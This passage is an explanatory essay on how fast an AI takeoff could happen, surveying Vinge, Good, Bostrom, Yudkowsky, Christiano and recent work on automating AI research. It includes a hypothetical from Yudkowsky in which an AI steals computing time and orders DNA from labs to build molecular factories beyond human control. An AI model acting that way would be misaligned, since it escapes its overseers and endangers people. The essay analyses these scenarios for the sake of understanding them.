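# Whether a technological takeoff could happen in days, hours or minutes, and why its timing is hard to predict

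## What a takeoff is and how its length is measured

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to artificial intelligence far beyond it, together with the technological change that follows. Writers disagree about whether one will ever happen, and those who expect one estimate that it would take anywhere from minutes to centuries. Much of the disagreement about length is about how technology and companies work, but some of it arises only because writers choose different events as the start and end of a takeoff.

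### The technological singularity

In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay on his friend and fellow mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x behaves regularly everywhere except at zero, where it has no value.

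In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and used the word more narrowly to mean the creation of minds more intelligent than humans, whether through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. To explain why one such mind would lead to more, he quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people could. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

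Vinge was making a claim about forecasting when he wrote that at the singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Technology forecasts usually assume, without saying so, that humans will do the inventing, at about human speed. Without that assumption, there is little to support them. Vinge compared humans with animals, which often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. An observer who knew only the history of animal life would have had a poor basis for guessing how fast humans would change the planet.

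Vinge (2005) later put the point more cautiously, writing in notes for a conference talk that nothing need become infinite at a singularity and that what lies beyond it is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. This is a much weaker claim than saying it is unknowable. The claim also concerns what happens after a singularity, and Vinge never took it to rule out guessing the date.

### Three questions that run together

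A takeoff's timing is the date it starts, and its duration is how long it lasts after that. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to the same years in a later talk (Vinge 2010). He also took seriously a duration of under 100 hours. His 25-year window for the start date is about 2,200 times as long as 100 hours.

Evidence about when a takeoff will happen often doesn't show how long it will last. Vinge based his window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. That trend may show roughly when machines will have enough power, but not whether the final stage will take a week or a decade. A person can consistently expect a takeoff that starts late in the century and lasts a weekend, or one that starts next year and lasts thirty years.

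*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how soon a takeoff would change software and how soon it would change the physical world. Its more than twenty authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They take seriously the possibility of very fast progress in AI itself, but also allow that systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have rules. For example, AI might greatly shorten the time needed to design a vaccine, but somebody would still have to manufacture the doses, ship them and inject them.

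Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that technology could advance by a century's worth in a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers, even if AI never enters runaway self-improvement. If they are right, the physical world could also change very fast by historical standards without anything Vinge would have called a hard takeoff. The claim that "everything could change in hours" is therefore ambiguous, because "everything" could mean only what is in the data centre or the world outside it as well.

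### Where each scale starts and stops the clock

Vinge's 2005 talk gives the plainest definitions of hard and soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, the transition takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and comes without obvious precursors. In a soft takeoff, it takes years, and people may argue afterwards about exactly when it began and ended. Common usage has stayed close to these definitions, with a hard takeoff lasting days or less and often coming without warning.

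Vinge defines a hard takeoff as one that is short and comes without warning. He likened its onset to that of an avalanche or an earthquake. An 80-hour takeoff that followed five years of obvious signs would be short enough to meet this definition, but it would not meet the requirement that there be no warning. The difference matters because those five years would be far more useful for preparing than the 80 hours.

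The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the other common scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Vinge's 100 hours, a little over four days, would be fast on Bostrom's scale. Vinge's soft takeoff of a few years would be moderate, and neither scale has a name for a takeoff of three weeks.

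Bostrom defines when a takeoff starts and ends more precisely than Vinge does. For Bostrom, it starts when a machine reaches roughly human level across the board, and his human baseline is an ordinary adult with the information sources and tools available in a developed country. It ends when the system reaches "strong superintelligence", meaning it is vastly more capable than all of present-day humanity combined. Between the two he marks a "crossover", the point after which the system's own work, rather than people's, mainly drives its further improvement. Vinge marks no crossover and gives no test for when a takeoff starts or ends. He measures the passage through the singularity itself, which in practice means from the onset of the runaway until the transition is complete.

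The same events can count as a moderate or a hard takeoff, depending on when the clock starts. Suppose a machine matches an ordinary adult at every mental task in January 2030. People improve it with its help for three years. In January 2033 it takes over its own improvement, and 72 hours later it is far more capable than all of humanity combined. On Bostrom's scale, this was a moderate takeoff that lasted three years. Someone who starts the clock when the machine begins improving itself, as Vinge's description suggests, would call it a hard takeoff that lasted three days.

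The starting point would be hard to fix even with perfect records, because machines do not reach human level in everything at once. Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at leading AI companies now hand all their coding to AI systems, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Whether such a system has "roughly human ability" depends on which tasks count. Requiring human performance at every task puts the start later and makes the takeoff shorter. The finish also depends on the standard chosen. Bostrom fixes it relative to the humanity of his own day, but better tools make people more capable too, and a standard that rose with their abilities would take longer to reach.

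Measuring the speed of progress avoids the need to define either endpoint. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion, in the modern sense, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. An intelligence explosion in this sense is not necessarily a hard takeoff, although the terms are often used as synonyms. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a year's worth would take about five weeks, which would qualify as an intelligence explosion. But if getting from human level to far beyond it required twenty years of work at today's pace, it would still take two years at the faster pace, which is too slow for a hard takeoff.

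The word "slow" causes the most confusion. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown over a period that long, so his takeoff is slow only compared with even faster ones. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that such language confuses smoothness with duration. In a smooth takeoff, AI systems help to develop AI throughout, while in a sharp one developers hardly use them for this until near the end. Because AI starts helping earlier in a smooth takeoff, it may well reach the same level of capability sooner.

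### How developers make an AI model, and what feeds back

Whether any of these lengths is realistic depends on how people build AI. A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers inside a computer program. Developers start with numbers that produce nonsense. They feed in text or other data, have the program predict what comes next, and use a procedure that adjusts every number slightly to make the next prediction a little better. They repeat this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialised chips. The whole computation is called a training run, and according to Chan and colleagues it can currently take three months or more. Afterwards developers usually train the model further, for instance by having it attempt mathematics or programming problems and learn from its successful attempts.

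Compute is the computing work available for training a model, for the experiments that come before a big training run, and for running the finished model for its users. A developer can get more compute by buying more or better chips, which means waiting for factories and data centres, or it can get more out of the chips it has. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If a better method doubles this efficiency, a model that used to need 1,000 chips for three months needs only about 500 for the same time, or the original 1,000 for about six weeks.

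This difference between chips and methods is why people can seriously discuss a takeoff lasting days. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, whereas a company can use an improved AI system for AI research almost at once. An explosion that needed new chip factories could not be over in a week, but construction times don't rule out one that fast if it relied on better methods and existing chips. The three-month training run would then be an obvious bottleneck, because nobody can speed it up and everything else has to wait for it.

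Putting the improved system back to work creates a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its own input. In a savings account, for example, the bank adds interest to the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest the next year. At 7% a year, the money doubles about every ten years, and that doubling time never shrinks. A feedback loop by itself gives steady growth, or slowing growth if each round adds a smaller percentage, as when a bank keeps cutting its rate. A runaway that doesn't depend on adding ever more people or chips requires each doubling to come sooner than the one before. Whether AI research works like that is one of the main points in dispute.

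Technology has long contained feedback loops. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips, but this alone has not caused a runaway. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work the machines themselves could take over. They cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. People were still closely involved in about three-quarters of the work, so the loop still runs largely at a human pace.

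### Who expects what

Vinge thought a hard takeoff plausible and even likely, though he hoped for a soft one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has long argued that a single system could improve too quickly for the rest of the world to control it. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. Chan and colleagues think years of AI progress could be compressed into months or less, though they call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Vinge listed the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec among those who expected the transition to take years. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people build on one another's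 inventions over decades or centuries. Hanson has also argued that machine intelligence could eventually make the economy double within months, so his view is hard to classify as slow. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, doubts that faster thinking would speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon limit it. Vinge also described how there might be no takeoff at all. If the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, each further gain of equal size requires multiplying the hardware again, and progress stalls even without a catastrophe.

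## The case for a takeoff of hours or days

The case for a takeoff within days rests on several assumptions. Machines would have to be good enough at designing machines to continue the work themselves, and they would have to work far faster than people. Each improvement would have to help enough with the next to keep progress going. For the takeoff to be hard in Vinge's sense, it would also have to start with little warning. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Vinge have each defended some version of this view, though none of them claims to know that a takeoff would last hours rather than months.

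### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argues that such a machine would design better machines than people can, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make.

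The argument that better machines lead to an explosion needs a further assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky (2013) treats it as the central issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The thesis is that, within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. After fifty generations, the machines are about 117 times as capable as the first. Now suppose the first successor is 10% better, the next 5% and the next 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

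Even the version that ends in an explosion does not imply any particular speed. Fifty generations take fifty years if each takes a year, and about two days if each takes an hour. The case for an explosion within days therefore needs a reason to think machines would get through the generations quickly.

### Thinking speed and copying

The usual argument for a takeoff of hours or days is that electronics is much faster than the brain. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and processors can communicate at the speed of light. Because neurons are so slow, anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. Brains compensate by doing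 many things in parallel, but many useful computations are hard to divide into parallel parts. Yudkowsky notes that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks, while a 2013 processor performs about a hundred trillion steps in a day.

A machine that thought like a skilled researcher but 1,000 times as fast would do ten years of thinking in about 88 hours, which is within Vinge's 100-hour limit. At a million times human speed, a year of thinking would take about 32 seconds and a century would take 53 minutes.

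These figures cover only the time spent thinking, which is just part of the time a project takes. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thought and one year of waiting for experiments, deliveries and computer runs. At 1,000 times human speed, the nine years shrink to a little over three days, so the project takes a year and three days. At a million times human speed, it takes a year and about five minutes. An AI running on chips that switch ten million times as fast as neurons also wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because it may need many more steps for each thought. Yudkowsky allows that the first advanced AI might think slowly even while using a large share of the world's computing power, in which case nobody could easily speed it up.

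How much the waiting matters varies by field. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people, rather than instruments, set the pace there. Astronomers already use every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. AI research is partly limited in the same way, because training runs and experiments compete for scarce chips.

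Software can also be copied. A human researcher takes decades to grow up and train, but a developer with one good AI researcher could run as many copies as the hardware allowed. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool what they have learned every hour, and adds that copies with a common goal would avoid much of the friction of human organisations. Yudkowsky argues that human groups waste much of their brainpower, and cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than fifty thousand people who voted on their moves over the internet. The team's strong players could not copy their skill into the weak ones, but AI systems might be able to. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged, because Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game.

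### Bostrom's equation

Speed and copying both increase the effort that goes into improving an AI. How much improvement the effort buys is a separate matter, and Bostrom puts the two together in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort spent on making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, defined as the inverse of how much it responds to a given amount of effort. None of these quantities has agreed units, and Bostrom says that without them the equation is merely qualitative. Recalcitrance can also change as the system improves. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain for them.

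After the crossover, the system supplies most of its own optimization power, so that power grows as the system becomes more intelligent. If we ignore outside help and assume that the system's design effort is proportional to its intelligence and that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year, then how long later doublings take depends on recalcitrance.

| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
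|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| stays the same | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| halves | 6 months | 17 hours | just under 2 years |

Reaching the crossover is therefore not enough for a runaway. With constant recalcitrance, the system grows at a constant percentage rate, like money in a savings account. On these assumptions, that rate keeps rising only if the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. In that case, most of the two years passes before anything very dramatic happens, and the last three doublings take about five days in total. Whether this counts as a hard takeoff depends on when you start timing it.

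Bostrom thinks both parts of the equation favour a fast takeoff. People would invest heavily in a system that had reached human level, and after the crossover the system's own work would add to its developers' efforts. He expects recalcitrance to be low at that point, partly because the system could quickly absorb what people have written and its developers could buy it more hardware. He concedes that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff has ever happened, and that the closest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took at least decades.

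*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, breaks his argument into ten steps and finds a gap in the part before the crossover. The argument requires either very fast growth while people still do most of the work, or a crossover close to human level. The guide uses Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, a negligible feedback loop. For the crossover to be near, the product has to do most of the work that goes into improving it. An AI system that can do research is a much better candidate than a search engine, but how much of the research it can do cannot be derived from Bostrom's equation.

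*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff is circular. Bostrom suggests, for example, that an AI might quickly cross the gap between a dull person and Einstein because that gap is tiny on the full scale of possible intelligence. The essay replies that a short distance implies a short time only if one already knows that progress is fast. Similarly, being able to read a whole library in an hour would not in itself shorten the time an AI needs to invent its successor. I don't think this criticism applies to the feedback argument, which is conditional. Growth accelerates if effort rises with intelligence and recalcitrance falls, but the equation alone gives no reason to expect a takeoff within days.

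### Yudkowsky's case

At seventeen, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen when computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months did the research themselves. By 2013 he doubted that hardware speed would play a key ongoing role in a takeoff. He expected the largest gains to come from better methods of thinking, followed by bigger or faster minds. He ranked having more minds last, because no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output.

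The duration of a takeoff depends mostly on how soon an AI can use each gain to make the next one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and their number doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast with the same multiplication factor.

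He offers this as a simple example of a chain reaction, not as evidence that AI behaves like uranium. He claims that AI could reinvest its gains promptly, by rewriting its own software or by buying, renting or stealing time on existing computers. He notes that a gain of 0.1% every hour is a far better investment than a hundredfold gain once a year. Compounded over a year, the hourly gain comes to about 6,300-fold.

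In his scenario, such an AI learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the proteins they send back to build molecular factories. He mentions that some of these laboratories promised results in 72 hours, which would take up most of Vinge's 100 hours. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since become very good at predicting protein structures, and no molecular factories have followed. This is weak evidence about what a far more general system could do, but it shows that predicting structures and building the factories are separate achievements.

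Yudkowsky was much less definite about the length of the whole process than his reputation suggests. He said the time an AI spends improving itself before it becomes superintelligent "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He added that slow projects hardly matter, because a faster one that starts later would overtake them.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a fast takeoff is more likely because a process that feeds its output back into itself should either stall or accelerate rapidly. For it to unfold over a few years, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to passing through a keyhole. A commenter, Phil, objected that someone who admits he can't predict the course of a takeoff shouldn't rule out one that lasts six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without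 knowing where an asteroid will go, meaning that he could judge a slower takeoff unlikely without predicting exactly how a takeoff would go.

Phil's next, better reply was that people will do the early work of improving the AI, perhaps for many years, and that even afterwards the AI will depend for a time on the human economy for parts. A takeoff that lasts months or years seems an unlikely coincidence only if a takeoff could begin on any timescale from microseconds to millennia. If it begins at the speed of human research and accelerates from there, that duration is less surprising.

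### How it might start

Yudkowsky expected a jump when AI systems could do AI theory as well as human researchers. He thought a slowly improving system might also speed up abruptly if it got much more hardware.

Vinge suggested three ways a hard takeoff might begin. It could be a side effect of an innocent experiment, a company could set it off, perhaps inadvertently, while pursuing a marketing coup, or it could be the chaotic climax of an arms race between militaries. Nobody sets out to cause a takeoff in any of the three, which may be why Vinge thought the event might be beyond rational planning.

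His example was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1983 and expanded into a novel two years later. In it, a researcher makes some of his own blood cells intelligent, and they multiply and remake first his body and then other people's. The story illustrates what an abrupt transition might be like, but it is not evidence that one is likely.

Vinge's more serious reason was the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, which he thought was perhaps the closest analogy to the singularity. People outpace natural selection by a factor of thousands. If machines outpaced people by the same factor, a decade of human progress would take a few days or less. The analogy is a reason to take a takeoff of days seriously, but it doesn't explain how one would happen, and people still had to wait for crops to grow and metal to cool, however fast they could think.

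### Diminishing returns, and the reply from evolution

Many people have questioned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If researchers find the easy improvements first, the remaining problems may get harder faster than the machines get smarter, and the explosion would never come. Yudkowsky calls the extreme version an "intelligence fizzle". In it, improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in, much as benefits grow only logarithmically in Vinge's scenario without a takeoff. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce 6.908 units of improvement. If the system puts those units back into the work, the total improvement rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

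Yudkowsky answers with the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains by much the same blind method for millions of years, and he sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so better thinking did not require exponentially larger brains. Our ancestors' brains also grew as they became more efficient. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had been worth little, a more efficient brain should have evolved to be smaller and use less energy. If such a crude process kept getting good returns, then in his view researchers who become better at research as they go should do far better.

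He draws a similar lesson from human history. People invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign the way they think. An AI could make all of these changes to itself, so he expects it to grow much faster than we have.

One difficulty, which Yudkowsky discusses at length, is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which let people build on what others had learned. A species can acquire language only once. If language accounts for most of the gap, better brains contributed less than they seem to have, and an AI might not be able to repeat the gain. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about what remains to be discovered, and the fossil record can't settle it.

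The evolutionary evidence counts against the fizzle, at least up to human level, but it is much less useful for estimating how long a takeoff would last. The improvement from early hominids to modern humans took about five million years, and Yudkowsky accepts that the difficulty of improving minds almost certainly differs between evolution, human engineers and AI systems. He also thinks science brought no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He mostly blames the way people organise research, which machines might avoid. But he grants that the problems themselves may have been getting harder, and machines would have to face those problems too.

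## The case for a takeoff of months or a few years

Many people who expect AI to accelerate its own development think a takeoff would last between a few months and a few years. They expect AI systems to be doing much of the research before any of them is far beyond human ability, and they think even the later systems will have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish.

### Christiano's argument and his test

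Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, somebody will build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an extraordinarily capable one. He also argues that this earlier system would transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better system would. The better system would then arrive in a world that earlier systems had already sped up.

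If he is right, the most capable system would have rivals nearly as good, and companies would already have used earlier AI to find many of the easy improvements. A single system would then have fewer quick gains left to make in a few days.

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also quotes a companion test, in which output doubles over eight years before it doubles over two. If a takeoff met both tests, annual growth would rise from the usual 3% or so through about 9% and 19% before reaching 100%.

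Perfectly smooth AI progress can fail this test, as the essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows with a simple example. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. If human output stays flat, AI output was only about 1% of human output four years before that year began, so world output grew by 98% in those four years, just short of doubling. The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows:

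| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Slow by Christiano's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 185% | Yes |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | Narrowly no |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12% | No |

If human output grew by 3% a year instead of staying flat, the middle case would pass. Ordinary economic growth unrelated to AI can therefore change a takeoff's category. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more broadly against using world output to measure the speed of a takeoff. Developers use their newest systems internally first, so AI research could accelerate a great deal before economic statistics changed much.

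In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky accepts that less capable precursors will exist but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. For example, he can think of no earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Sometimes the effect depends on crossing a threshold, and sometimes rules keep a useful technology out of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes most of the time. He mainly expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly ends it. He is happy to argue that the economy will not double over four years before it first doubles within one, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as the one-year doubling.

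These examples show that Christiano's second step does not always hold. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that imperfect AI will speed up AI research, because a company doesn't need a regulator's approval to have its own model write code, and companies already do this on a large scale. Chan and colleagues report that the resulting productivity gains are still too small to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips, but that newer systems are probably getting close to that point.

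### Compressing years of AI research

Later versions of the argument are mostly about AI research, with changes to the world economy coming afterwards. *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that automating AI research would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, even if AI couldn't do every human job. He expected automated researchers to make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and robotics and other sciences to follow "within years". He wrote this before there was much evidence of AI systems doing research, so his figure is best read as an early forecast.

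In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that bottlenecks will slow progress but may not stop it from accelerating. Better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, each round of research could take less time than the last, even though no round can start until the previous one has finished.

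Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated the probabilities of different amounts of acceleration. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with different plausible values for uncertain quantities. They concluded that a software-driven explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but that it was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

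The result depends partly on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Various people estimated how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become, and others reviewed their answers. In the discussion that followed, one author called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that the range should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that several years of progress could plausibly be compressed into a shorter time than it is evidence against a much larger compression.

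The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a fast version of such a takeoff in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, an AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence follows nine months later, in December. The group has since revised its dates, and its forecasts allow for takeoffs shorter or longer than nine months.

### How Chan and colleagues get to months

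Chan and colleagues first estimate how many AI researchers a company could run if AI systems matched human experts. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Allowing for uncertainty, the range is two million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, and that the company would use all its computing power for research instead of serving customers.

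Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's work and compete for chips. The paper's worked example starts from today's pace, with no initial jump. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. The example supposes that AI has just taken over all AI research, so each improvement in software also expands the research workforce. With average values from earlier research on three areas of AI, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The second takes about three and a half months and the ninth about two weeks. The first nine take about 17 months in total, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

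The first nine doublings make the software about 500 times as efficient. They take about a year and a half, compared with about 40 months at today's pace, so most of the period is less dramatic than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. But if the pattern continued, the tenth doubling would take about twelve days, and infinitely many more would follow within seven weeks of the ninth.

Chan and colleagues note that the formula must fail at some point, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. How long a takeoff lasts depends heavily on where the formula fails. If it fails soon after the ninth doubling, progress levels off at roughly ten times today's pace. If it holds for another ten doublings, the last of them takes about a day, and the end of a year-and-a-half takeoff looks much like the takeoff Yudkowsky described.

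### What the estimate assumes

For years of progress to fit into months, AI must be able to do essentially all of AI research, including the parts that are hardest to automate. The AI workforce must also grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and keep doing so as software improves several hundredfold. The uncertainty is wide enough that the loop could be too weak to accelerate at all in two of the three areas of research. The calculation also treats doubling the efficiency of AI as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable when the improvement makes each AI more capable instead of cheaper to run.

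A limited supply of chips could also slow a takeoff. Researchers test new methods on small models before using them on large ones, and nobody outside the companies knows how large those tests have to be. If experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, but chips may not be much of an obstacle if small tests remain informative. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and do not claim to settle the question.

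The estimate may also exaggerate what better software can do. The historical data come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some gains that seem to come from better methods may have depended on the extra computing power. Economists have mostly tested such formulas on growth of a few percent a year, far from the rates in the example.

Other omissions could make the estimate too low. Most studies of research returns ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run. A more capable AI might also achieve things that no number of weaker ones could, just as a crowd of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models based on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Since developers could pursue both kinds of improvement, he suggests that these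 models give something like a lower bound on what might happen.

Even a fast takeoff in this model would not mean that AI surpassed people in everything at once. AI research suits rapid automated improvement because a system can make a change, run a test and measure whether it worked. Biology often depends on slower and noisier experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

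### Why days look too short

A takeoff of days requires each round of improvement to be extremely short or extremely productive. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time each round takes the generation time. He shows that capability can rise towards infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the generation time stays fixed, capability remains finite at every date, however much each round adds. He therefore thinks any period of faster-than-exponential progress will very likely end when rounds can't get any shorter.

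The ninth doubling in the worked example takes about two weeks, while a major training run currently takes three months or more. To keep that pace, developers would have to get most of their later gains by improving existing models, or make new training runs much shorter. Both may be possible, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go. If the shortest useful round took two weeks, Vinge's 100 hours would cover less than a third of one round, and a hard takeoff would require a single improvement that took AI from human level to far beyond it.

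People who expect a takeoff within days can reply that software changes need not wait for a new training run, and that an AI might find ways to test ideas in minutes. Whether they are right depends on how much of an AI's ability can change without retraining, which the growth formulas leave out. Christiano's argument gives another reason to doubt that one improvement would be enough. If weaker systems have spent years trying to improve AI, they would probably have already found, at least in part, any change that takes a few minutes and makes AI vastly more capable.

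### Why decades look too long

People who expect a takeoff to last months or a few years, rather than decades, stress how quickly an AI workforce can grow. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to increase 100-fold. The price of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If those rates continued, the same budget would support 100 times as many AI researchers after between eight months and a little over two years. Some of the decline comes from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce that increase, but probably not seventy years.

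Chan and colleagues also ask what would happen if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow a lot, which suggests that research labour is one of the things now limiting it. This is some reason to expect more labour to speed progress up, but the two cases are not symmetrical, because extra researchers could run short of other resources they need, just as a restaurant that went from ten cooks to a hundred would soon run out of stoves.

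Even with bottlenecks of that kind, a takeoff could still happen within a few years. If AI made 90% of research work instantaneous and the rest got no faster, twenty years of work would take two. If half the work stayed at its present speed, it would take ten. Work by Davidson and other economists suggests that rapidly automating both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

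## The case for decades, or for no runaway at all

Some writers think the parts of research and of the economy that AI can't speed up will hold back the rest for decades. Others doubt that the feedback loop is strong enough to cause a runaway. Few of them deny that AI already helps to improve AI, and some expect very rapid progress without an explosion.

### Hanson's argument against a lone winner

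In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson mainly disputed whether a takeoff would be local, meaning that a single AI or project would leave everyone else behind. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from the debate, Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, and noted that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

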